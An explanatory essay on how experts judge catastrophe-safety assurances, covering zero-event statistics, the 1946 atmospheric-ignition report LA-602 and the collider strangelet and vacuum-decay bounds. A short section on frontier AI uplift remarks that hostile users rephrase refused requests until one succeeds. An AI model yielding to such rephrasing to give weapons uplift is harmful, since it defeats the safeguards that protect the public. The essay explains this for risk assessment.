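# How experts judge claims that a new technology cannot cause a catastrophe

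## What experts are asked to certify

Scientists sometimes have to tell a government, a funder or a company whether an untried technology could cause a catastrophe. Physicists faced this question in the 1940s, when they calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and again around 2000, when critics feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Biologists have faced it over engineered organisms, and engineers over nuclear reactors. AI companies now face it over whether their models might help someone make a weapon. In such cases, experts give an assurance, which is a reasoned claim to a decision-maker that a technology will not cause a stated harm.

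Safety officials can assess familiar hazards by counting accidents. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, and they cannot wait for accident data because even one occurrence would be too many. They must still make a decision. Price (2023) points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that doing nothing is itself one of the options, so assessors have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements.

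In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson observed that the only people able to judge a leading-edge experiment are often the people running it or their colleagues. A thorough assessment may also need the knowledge that the experimenters hope to gain.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are spread across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. Uncertainty covers cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unusual. An insurer who cannot tell which house will burn can still pool thousands of houses and predict how many will, but the first use of a new technology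 has no such pool. Knight thought that a sensible person hardly ever treats a decision as completely isolated, since errors on many decisions tend to offset one another, but he made an exception for a decision that puts one's whole fortune or life at stake.

Experts face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) used the term for policy problems that run decades ahead. Their definition covers the model, the probability distributions and the value that different parties put on the outcomes. They also warn that the forces that dominate the long-term future may be very different from today's and hard to imagine from present experience.

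An assurance can rest on very precise numbers and still be deeply uncertain, because uncertainty can enter an analysis in several places. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) count any departure from complete determinism as uncertainty, and they distinguish uncertainty about the system's boundary, the model's structure, its inputs and its parameters. More measurements usually reduce uncertainty about a parameter, but they may do nothing about a mechanism that the modeller left out. Walker and colleagues note that new knowledge can even increase uncertainty by exposing overlooked processes.

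### Four claims behind the word "safe"

A statement that a technology is safe may mean that the catastrophe is impossible, that its probability is below some value, that the technology lacks the capability to cause it, or that safeguards will stop it. Public statements often do not distinguish between these meanings, although the evidence for one may be useless for another.

The physicist Hans Bethe regarded the ignition of the atmosphere as impossible in practice. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Bethe said through an intermediary in 2000 that the wartime analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because there was no plausible way to reach the conditions ignition would need. Anyone who accepts a claim of this kind is trusting that the theory behind it is right and that nobody has missed a route to catastrophe.

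A claim about a bound is weaker and easy to misread. An upper bound is a value that, according to some argument, the true probability does not exceed. It is not an estimate of that probability. One group of physicists who reviewed a collider on Long Island put the chance of a particular catastrophe over ten years at less than 2 in 100 million. Kent stresses that their analysis was entirely consistent with a true risk of zero. Readers misread the bound if they take it as the actual odds or as proof that the catastrophe cannot happen.

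Claims that a technology lacks a capability can go out of date even if the technology stays the same. In 1999, as Johnson recounts, physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energies needed to form a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction near Geneva, could produce one. Their result did not show that such a black hole would do any harm, but the 1999 argument no longer held and physicists needed a different one.

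Someone who relies on safeguards concedes that the technology could do harm but expects something else to prevent it. Quigley, Revie and Dawson give an example in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. After a serious incident with a wrongly placed feeding tube, a hospital requires a radiology consultant to check the position of every new tube on an x-ray. The tube is as dangerous as before, so patients are safer only if the consultant is available and reads the x-ray correctly, and if no hurried colleague skips the check.

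### The parts of an assurance

A fully stated assurance has five parts: a harm scenario, a mechanism, one or more conditions the assurance depends on, a safety margin and the supporting evidence. The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 provides an example.

The harm scenario is what would happen and to whom. In this case, the shuttle explodes after launch and kills its crew of seven, who have no means of escape. The mechanism is how that would happen. Cold weather stiffens the O-rings, elastic seals in the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas gets past them. A load-bearing condition is a fact about physics, biology, people or equipment that must hold for the assurance to be true. Here, it is that the O-rings still seal at the temperature on the launch pad. The safety margin is the gap between the expected conditions and those in which the load-bearing condition would fail.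 For the O-rings, it would be a number of degrees. The supporting evidence is any reason to believe in the condition and the margin, such as tests of cold seals or inspections of seals recovered from earlier flights.

On the eve of the launch, Price writes, the forecast was below freezing. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier and now concluded that a launch would be too dangerous. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but gave way when NASA officials objected. In Price's account, nothing in the exchange established that the seals would work in the cold.

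An overall risk figure was no substitute for knowing the condition on which the launch's safety depended. NASA's management told the commission of inquiry that it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that the engineers he surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. An outsider could not have chosen between these figures without more information. Knowing the condition and the weather forecast would at least have allowed the outsider to ask whether the condition would be met at launch.

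### Zero events in N trials

Sometimes people have already run a technology, or something close to it, many times without incident, and they offer the clean record as evidence. How much it supports is a matter of simple probability. Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of causing the event and that the trials are independent. The chance that all N trials pass without the event is then (1 − p)^N. To find the 95% upper bound, one looks for the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

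(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N.

If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The bound is 3% after 100 trials without an event and 0.3% after 1,000. This rule goes back to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when they reported no deaths in a series of keyhole operations. They give the rule for series of more than 30 cases.

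The 3/N bound is a pessimistic reading of the record, and Quigley and colleagues object to treating it as the most likely value. For a record with no events, they propose a best estimate of 2/(5N), chosen to minimize the largest expected error. For 1,000 trials without an event, that is 0.04%. In their feeding-tube example, a hospital had 2 complications in 500 insertions (0.4%) before it introduced an x-ray check, and none in 125 afterwards. The 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the later period, six times the old rate, so it cannot confirm any improvement. Quigley and colleagues read their best estimate, 0.32%, as a reduction in risk. That seems generous, because if the check had achieved nothing and the rate had stayed at 0.4%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 insertions.

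Both formulas hold only if the trials are independent. A thousand trials that share a batch of material, an operator or a hidden fault may provide far fewer than a thousand independent results. If the trials form 20 groups, and all the trials in a group succeed or fail together, there are only 20 independent results and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

They also depend on the trials resembling the use that the decision-maker is about to permit. Self-driving cars are the standard example. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article on work by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate) to show at 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The safety engineer Koopman (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous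 Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles already driven. Another contributor to the discussion agrees that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong but would keep the calculation as a best case, since a claim that fails even when every mile counts in its favour is too optimistic.

The same contributor notes, however, that designers already know something about whether a car will crash, so the test miles add to confidence they already had. Statisticians call such earlier knowledge an informative prior, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general case for using it. A cautious 95% bound can be counterproductive when used in a further calculation, and the paper advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for a surgical technique that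 resembles older ones, but it is harder to follow under deep uncertainty, because the experts disagree about the prior knowledge itself.

### Why one in a million is not negligible

Whether a bound on the probability of a catastrophe is low enough depends on the size of the loss. The usual first step is to multiply the probability by the loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a shuttle with seven people aboard is an expected loss of 0.000007 lives. The same chance of killing everyone alive, about eight billion people, is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Price states the general principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it needs to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

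Kent applied this arithmetic to the collider bound of 2 in 100 million. With a world population of six billion, that bound allows an expected loss of up to 120 lives. He thought it clear that the authorities would not have approved the experiment if they had been certain it would kill 120 people.

The leader of an expert panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the number of deaths "absurd". Kent defends it with two premises: a community should not prefer a gamble with deaths to a certain loss equal to the gamble's average toll, and many deaths in a single event are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Anyone who accepts both must consider a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people at least as bad as the certain death of 120. People do disregard personal risks of that size, which Kent compares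 to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. That does not weaken the argument, because if six billion people each ran such a risk separately, about 120 of them would die.

The figure of 120 is an upper bound on expected deaths, and the true expectation may be zero. Kent uses it only to test whether the bound would be enough without any other argument, and that test should use the worst value the bound allows. A conservative bound can mislead when used in further calculations, and it would do so here if someone quoted 120 as a forecast of deaths.

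Price concedes that a large enough benefit might justify running a risk, but says it cannot make the risk negligible. Telling the public that a risk is justified is different from telling them it is negligible. A more troublesome objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price grants that this is reasonable and sees no way to avoid relying on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. That is a good reason to ask them for a definite mechanism before multiplying the disaster's probability by its size.

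The acceptable probability is ultimately a political and legal choice, but arithmetic gives a sense of scale. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, its probability must be below 1 in 8 billion for the expected loss to be less than one life. By the 3/N rule, establishing this through testing alone would take 24 billion independent trials without a catastrophe. Assurance on this scale therefore also requires some knowledge of how the harm would come about.

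### AI models and uplift

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Weapons experts worry about someone using such a model to make something that kills many people. That person also has textbooks, search engines and perhaps knowledgeable friends, so a correct answer from the model is not by itself evidence of danger. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. If 20 people in 100 complete a task with the internet alone, and 30 in a comparable 100 complete it with the internet and the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A developer can argue that the model lacks the capability needed to cause the harm (an inability argument) or that refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring prevent misuse of a capable model (a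 safeguard argument). Neither argument claims that the attack is impossible. A clean test record is also weaker evidence here than it would be for a machine, because a hostile user chooses questions deliberately and can rephrase a refused request until one version gets through.

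## Calculations from physical law and the ignition of the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began to ask whether a single explosion could set off a nuclear reaction that would consume the atmosphere. They had no earlier atomic explosions to learn from, but they could use nuclear physics to calculate whether such a reaction would keep going once it had started.

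### How the question arose

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Light nuclei can release energy by fusion, in which two nuclei collide and join or rearrange. Because nuclei repel each other electrically, they fuse only if they meet at very high speed, which requires extreme heat. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller in 1941 that a fission explosion could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In July 1942, Teller met a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, and they began to discuss fusion.

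Bethe described the meeting in a 1991 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the nitrogen in the air if it could ignite deuterium. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this was a terrible possibility and took it to his superior, Arthur Compton, in Chicago. The two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan, according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Compton later recalled that they had concluded more experiments were needed to rule out the danger.

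Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was soon convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too after he returned from seeing Compton. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos for a more thorough treatment.

The detailed version now public is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually cited by its Los Alamos number, LA-602. Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin wrote it in 1946, and the US government declassified it in 1979.

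### The energy balance in LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller started with a region of air already heated to a given temperature, rather than simulating an explosion. They then compared how fast fusion would add energy with how fast radiation would remove it.

They began with the gains. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. In the most energetic reaction that could help to spread the fire, two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and release 17.7 MeV. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit suited to the energy of single nuclei. The frequency of the reaction depends on its cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. For each nitrogen nucleus, the rate of gain is

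gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10^19), σ is the cross section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the angle brackets denote an average over all the speeds found at that temperature. The factor of ½ prevents each colliding pair from counting twice. If σ is the same at all speeds, the gain grows with the square root of the temperature.

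The losses come from electrons. Fusion products share their energy quickly with other nuclei, which have a similar mass, and more slowly with the much lighter electrons. When a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The electrons stay cooler than the nuclei and settle at the temperature at which they radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

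The three physicists also had to consider a fireball so large that it might trap its own X-rays. They argued that the trapped radiation would also have to be heated, and that fusion produces far too little energy to do this. A rough calculation supports their argument. If every nitrogen nucleus in a volume of air fused and none of the energy escaped, matter and radiation would settle at no more than about 17 million degrees, whereas the temperatures that worried the physicists were above 100 billion.

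They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It falls as the air gets hotter, and Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their lowest reported value as about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. They called this feature disquieting. Even at that point, the air would lose about 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained.

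If the ratio of energy lost to energy gained is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction must die out. Suppose a bomb heats some air to 10 MeV. The air loses energy faster than fusion replaces it, so it cools. At 9 MeV the losses still exceed the gains, and the air keeps cooling until fusion has practically stopped. The reaction could spread only if gains caught up with losses at some ignition temperature, and according to the calculation there is no such temperature. The conclusion therefore does not depend on knowing how hot a bomb can make the air.

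### Assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV, although most would release less. They also assumed that the fusion products deposited all their energy on the spot, although some of it would leave the hot region. For the cross section they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10^-24 square centimetres), which assumes that every pair of nuclei that touch will react. In one version of the calculation they ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart.

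"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considered other reactions that could release energy. Intense heat over the sea would raise clouds of steam and so bring hydrogen into the air, but the paper put the cross section for hydrogen on nitrogen at no more than about 1 barn and concluded that hydrogen would not add much. Particles from a first fusion might also strike fresh nitrogen. Some measurements existed for neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen, and even the peak cross sections were only about an eighth of a barn, one-sixteenth of the value assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen.

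### What the physicists had measured

The assurance depended on three conditions. The most important was that nitrogen nuclei do not react much more often than the calculation assumed. If the true rate were more than 1.6 times the assumed one, and nothing else changed, energy gains would exceed losses near 10 MeV. In 1946 the evidence for this condition came from theory and from the measurements with lighter particles. Wiescher calls the cross section a crude estimate that most likely gave a reliable upper limit.

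The calculation used the geometric cross section to estimate how likely nuclei were to fuse. Physicists tested this estimate in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure such reactions. Alexander Zucker, who carried out the work, noted that for security reasons nobody told him directly why anyone wanted the numbers. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than this, so the estimate had overstated the danger.

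The second condition, that hot air radiates its energy away as fast as the theory predicts, had more experimental support. Compton, a leading authority on how radiation and electrons interact, had estimated the losses. During the war, physicists at the University of Notre Dame used a particle accelerator to study such processes for the Manhattan Project, and Wiescher writes that their results confirmed Compton's figures. The physicists measured the underlying processes in the laboratory because nobody could heat a mass of air to 10 MeV and measure how fast it cooled.

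The third condition was the size of the heated region, which the physicists had to calculate. A tiny hot spot would lose its fusion products to the cold air around it, so the dangerous region had to be tens of metres in radius. The report's abstract, much of which Discover reprints in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, puts the volume of a bomb that could heat this much air at more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size of a cube ten metres on each side. Even then, the physicists argued, X-rays leaving a large fireball would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy, which would help prevent ignition.

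The temperature therefore contributes more to the safety margin than the factor of 1.6 does. Wiescher and Langanke say that a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times lower than the temperature at which the factor is smallest. At a few million degrees, the nuclei hardly ever overcome their repulsion.

### The reservations in the report

The abstract of LA-602 ends by calling a chain reaction in air impossible, but the last page is more guarded. It says that the report's arguments make it "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread is less likely still. LA-602 treats the burning as a simple advancing front, and concedes a "distant" possibility that some less simple mode of burning might sustain itself. It adds that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and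 radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, the report calls further work "highly desirable".

The two endings are compatible if "impossible" applies only to the processes modelled in the paper. An official who read only the abstract would not have learned about the possible gap or the request for more work.

### What the physicists knew before the first test

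LA-602 cannot have provided the assurance for the first test, because the report is dated 14 August 1946 and the Trinity test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Popular accounts often get the order wrong. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), for example, places Teller and Konopinski's report about six months before the explosion.

Bethe made his own check in 1942 and recalled that Konopinski had written "one or two very good papers" on the subject. Historians have found references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. The wartime argument probably resembled the later one, but how closely is unclear.

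In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the air, so he had a motive to make the earlier uncertainty look large by comparison. Still, his remark is one of the few surviving comments by a participant on how good the pre-test evidence was.

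Those who watched the explosion varied in their confidence that the atmosphere would not ignite. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about ignition that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. The flash was so long and bright that James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

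### The "three in a million" figure

A much-repeated number seems to show that the physicists estimated the probability of the catastrophe. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, based on an interview with Compton. In Kent's summary, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same threshold. Horgan gives "slightly less" than one in three million, which is nine times smaller, so the number has evidently changed in the retelling.

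Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which a reader could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energy rates. Converting it into odds would require estimates of how likely each input was to be wrong, and by how much, and of the chance that the analysis omitted a mechanism, none of which the report provides.

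Kent thinks Compton probably did make the remark attributed to him, because Compton never corrected the article, which made him look reckless with the future of humanity. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since Kent also notes that the article caused no controversy, so Compton may have felt little pressure to respond.

Bethe consistently rejected the figure, but his explanations for it varied. In the 1970s he blamed the interviewer, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. In 1991 he told Horgan that the idea had kept "spooking" in Compton's mind because Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. In 2000 he blamed Compton, suggesting in a message that an intermediary passed to Kent that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head"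 and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe's language about ignition had also hardened. *Time* quoted him telling a Senate committee, not long after the war, that it "seems extremely unlikely".

None of these accounts identifies a calculation behind the number, so the number is poor evidence of the actual risk, though it may be better evidence of the risk Compton was willing to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. If Kent is right about the interview, Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought a risk of that size was roughly the most the war could justify.

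### Every temperature, but only the listed reactions

A calculation from physical law can cover an unlimited number of cases. A thousand harmless explosions would be weak evidence about a bomb a thousand times more powerful, but the energy balance applied to such a bomb before anyone had built it, because it held at every temperature. This mattered when weapons grew from Trinity's 20 kilotons to many megatons. Designers could also badly misjudge a bomb's power. An argument that depended on the predicted yield would have failed at the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which released about fourteen megatons, according to press figures in Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, instead of the expected four to six.

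The balance in LA-602 was for air, and it could not rule out reactions that nobody had included. Early in 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that an explosion might start fusion in the sea. Bridgman, a Nobel laureate for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that no one has enough imagination to foresee everything that could happen so far outside past experience. Water is much denser than air and is made of hydrogen and oxygen, so it needed its own analysis. Wiescher explains that the oceans were safe because oxygen very rarely captures a hydrogen nucleus and releases little energy when it does.

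In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, asked what conditions would allow a nuclear detonation to spread through air or water. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the ocean could sustain one under any circumstances. The ocean would need about twenty times its actual proportion of deuterium, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start the detonation.

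Physicists could try to list every relevant reaction because the problem was unusually well defined. Air and seawater contain only a few abundant elements, and physicists could work out from the measured masses of their nuclei which reactions can release energy. The remaining doubt in LA-602 was about the ways those reactions might spread, which are harder to list.

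## Evidence from nature and the safety of particle colliders

A particle collider drives two beams of particles into each other at almost the speed of light. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and again before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), critics asked whether such collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists had assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere by listing known nuclei and their reactions. They could not do the same for colliders, because the critics feared particles that may not exist and whose properties nobody can calculate with confidence. Instead, physicists looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally.

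### The three feared events

Vacuum decay would be a change in empty space. Physicists think of the vacuum as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or solid, and some have speculated that ours is not the state of lowest energy. If they are right, a violent enough disturbance might start a change to a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

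A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that would contain many strange quarks as well as the lighter up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would be dangerous because it would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and stay harmlessly in the wall of the collider.

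The third fear was a microscopic black hole that absorbs the matter around it. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to review all three dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999) found that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole, even if all the energy went into the smallest plausible volume. They also thought a dangerous strangelet was very unlikely, because they doubted each of the four conditions it would require: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, a collision would have to produce such a lump, and the lump would have to settle at a negative charge.

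### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei and other particles that arrive from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. If collisions at a given energy could start a catastrophe, cosmic rays should already have started one.

This argument is older than RHIC. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a committee of seven that met at Berkeley in January 1978 and spent a day and a half considering whether the Bevalac, an accelerator there, might create a superdense form of matter that would grow by absorbing its surroundings. The committee's one-page report gave theoretical reasons against this and added that particles of similar energy had bombarded the Moon for billions of years without any such result.

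Piet Hut and Martin Rees put numbers to the argument in 1983, in *How Stable Is Our Vacuum?* A bubble of new vacuum travels at the speed of light, so it would already have reached us if it had started anywhere in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light has had time to arrive. Hut and Rees therefore counted the collisions in that region. In the updated version that Busza and colleagues used, iron nuclei have collided there about 10^47 times at RHIC's energy of 100 GeV per nucleon or more. (A GeV is 1,000 MeV, and a nucleon is a proton or a neutron.)

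RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Dividing this by the 10^47 cosmic-ray collisions between iron nuclei gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^-36 on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay, provided that iron is a fair substitute for the gold nuclei in RHIC's beams. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Both colliding nuclei must be that heavy, so the number of cosmic-ray collisions falls by a factor of 100,000 squared, or 10^10, and the bound weakens to 2 × 10^-26.

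In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) made the same comparison for the LHC. CERN's management had set up their group, the LHC Safety Assessment Group. In the LHC each proton carries 7,000 GeV. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 100 million GeV to produce an equally violent collision with a stationary proton, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least that much energy have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10^17 collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the collider's working life. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 in the visible universe.

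These counts apply directly to vacuum decay, because a bubble would expand at the speed of light no matter how fast the colliding particles were moving. Strangelets and black holes are harder to rule out because they can do harm only after they come to rest in matter, and the debris of a cosmic-ray collision moves very fast.

### What the Moon's survival can show

Busza and colleagues chose the Moon as their test of strangelets because it has no atmosphere and its surface contains much iron. Cosmic-ray nuclei strike other heavy nuclei directly there, whereas on Earth they mostly hit the light nuclei of the air.

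The RHIC safety committee estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon about 10^28 times at energies above 10 GeV per nucleon. That is roughly the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the committee thought it more likely than RHIC's energy to produce strangelets. The committee then revised its calculation to allow for strangelets that break up before they stop. It assumed that a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely to come to rest intact than one made at RHIC, which leaves the equivalent of 10^22 collisions. If those collisions together produced fewer than one dangerous strangelet, the 2 × 10^11 collisions at RHIC have a combined chance of at most 2 × 10^-11 of producing one.

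This bound depends heavily on which lunar collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's. The table gives the revised bounds for ten years of running, and the bound of 2 in 100 million that Dar and colleagues derived from exploding stars. The last column shows the expected deaths for each bound, using Kent's calculation.

| Natural collisions treated as equivalent | Evidence | Upper bound on catastrophe | Expected deaths at the bound |
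|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | Moon | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, lower energy | Moon | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | Moon | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | Moon | No useful bound | No useful bound |
| Heavy nuclei on heavy nuclei, RHIC energy | Supernovae | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |

The lunar collisions that most resemble RHIC's therefore give the least reassurance. Busza and colleagues preferred the first row because they expected iron to make strangelets nearly as well as gold, and low-energy collisions to make them more readily than high-energy ones. An argument based on that row depends on their theory of how strangelets form as well as on the Moon's survival.

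### Fast and slow products

All the lunar bounds depend on the assumption that a strangelet produced by a cosmic ray can stop in the Moon without breaking up. Dar and colleagues showed how this assumption could fail.

In RHIC, two nuclei of equal energy collide head-on and their momenta cancel, so a strangelet formed at the centre of the collision could be almost at rest in the laboratory. If it moved at less than about a tenth of the speed of light, it would have a fair chance of surviving its collisions with other nuclei, and it would stop within about a centimetre of water, or one gram per square centimetre of other material. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would keep the ray's forward motion and travel at very nearly the speed of light. It would have little chance of surviving even one of the many nuclear collisions needed to stop it. Cosmic rays could therefore have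 made strangelets on the Moon for billions of years without harming it, even if a strangelet made at RHIC could survive and remain in the Earth.

Most theorists expected strangelets to form mainly among the fast fragments of the colliding nuclei, some of which would be slow relative to the Moon. Busza and colleagues called the distribution of speeds that invalidates the lunar bounds "bizarre". Dar and colleagues also found it contrary to expectation, but they were considering the worst case, so they looked for a natural collision with slow products.

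### The supernova bound

Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet almost head-on in interstellar space. Any strangelet from such a collision would be slow, so it would drift with the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star. It would then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers would notice if this happened often.

Let p be the chance that one collision at RHIC's energy makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. From measurements of cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues calculated that the suitable collisions over 10 billion years would leave about 10^-41 × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun gathers its gas from about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so the chance that it contains a strangelet is

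10^57 × 10^-41 × p = 10^16 × p

A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10^10 stars. If strangelets destroyed that share of them over 10 billion years, the galaxy would lose

2.5 × 10^10 × 10^16 × p ÷ 10^10 = 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year

Astronomers see fewer than 5 supernovae per galaxy in 1,000 years, or 0.005 a year. Dar and colleagues allowed for strangelets destroying up to half that number of additional stars, or 0.0025 a year. The rate stays below this limit only if the chance of a collision producing a dangerous strangelet is less than 10^-19. RHIC was to make 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so its chance of producing a dangerous strangelet would be at most 2 × 10^-9 a year, or 2 × 10^-8 over ten years.

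The calculation accounts for the difference in speed, but it depends on new conditions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for ways these conditions might fail. A strangelet might last long enough to stop in the Earth but decay during the millions of years before it became part of a star. It might become harmless when it absorbed hydrogen, the main element in interstellar gas, but grow when it absorbed the Earth's heavier nuclei. The limit of a tenth of the speed of light might also be too high. The strength of the bound is proportional to the cube of that speed, so halving the limit would make the bound eight times weaker.

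Kent also argued that the Moon would give no useful bound if only collisions between two gold-like nuclei made strangelets in significant numbers, even if the strangelets formed at the speeds Busza and colleagues expected. He questioned, too, whether a positively charged strangelet would be harmless everywhere. In the Sun, pressure would overcome the electrical repulsion, so a spacecraft that carried contaminated collider parts there might conceivably start a runaway reaction.

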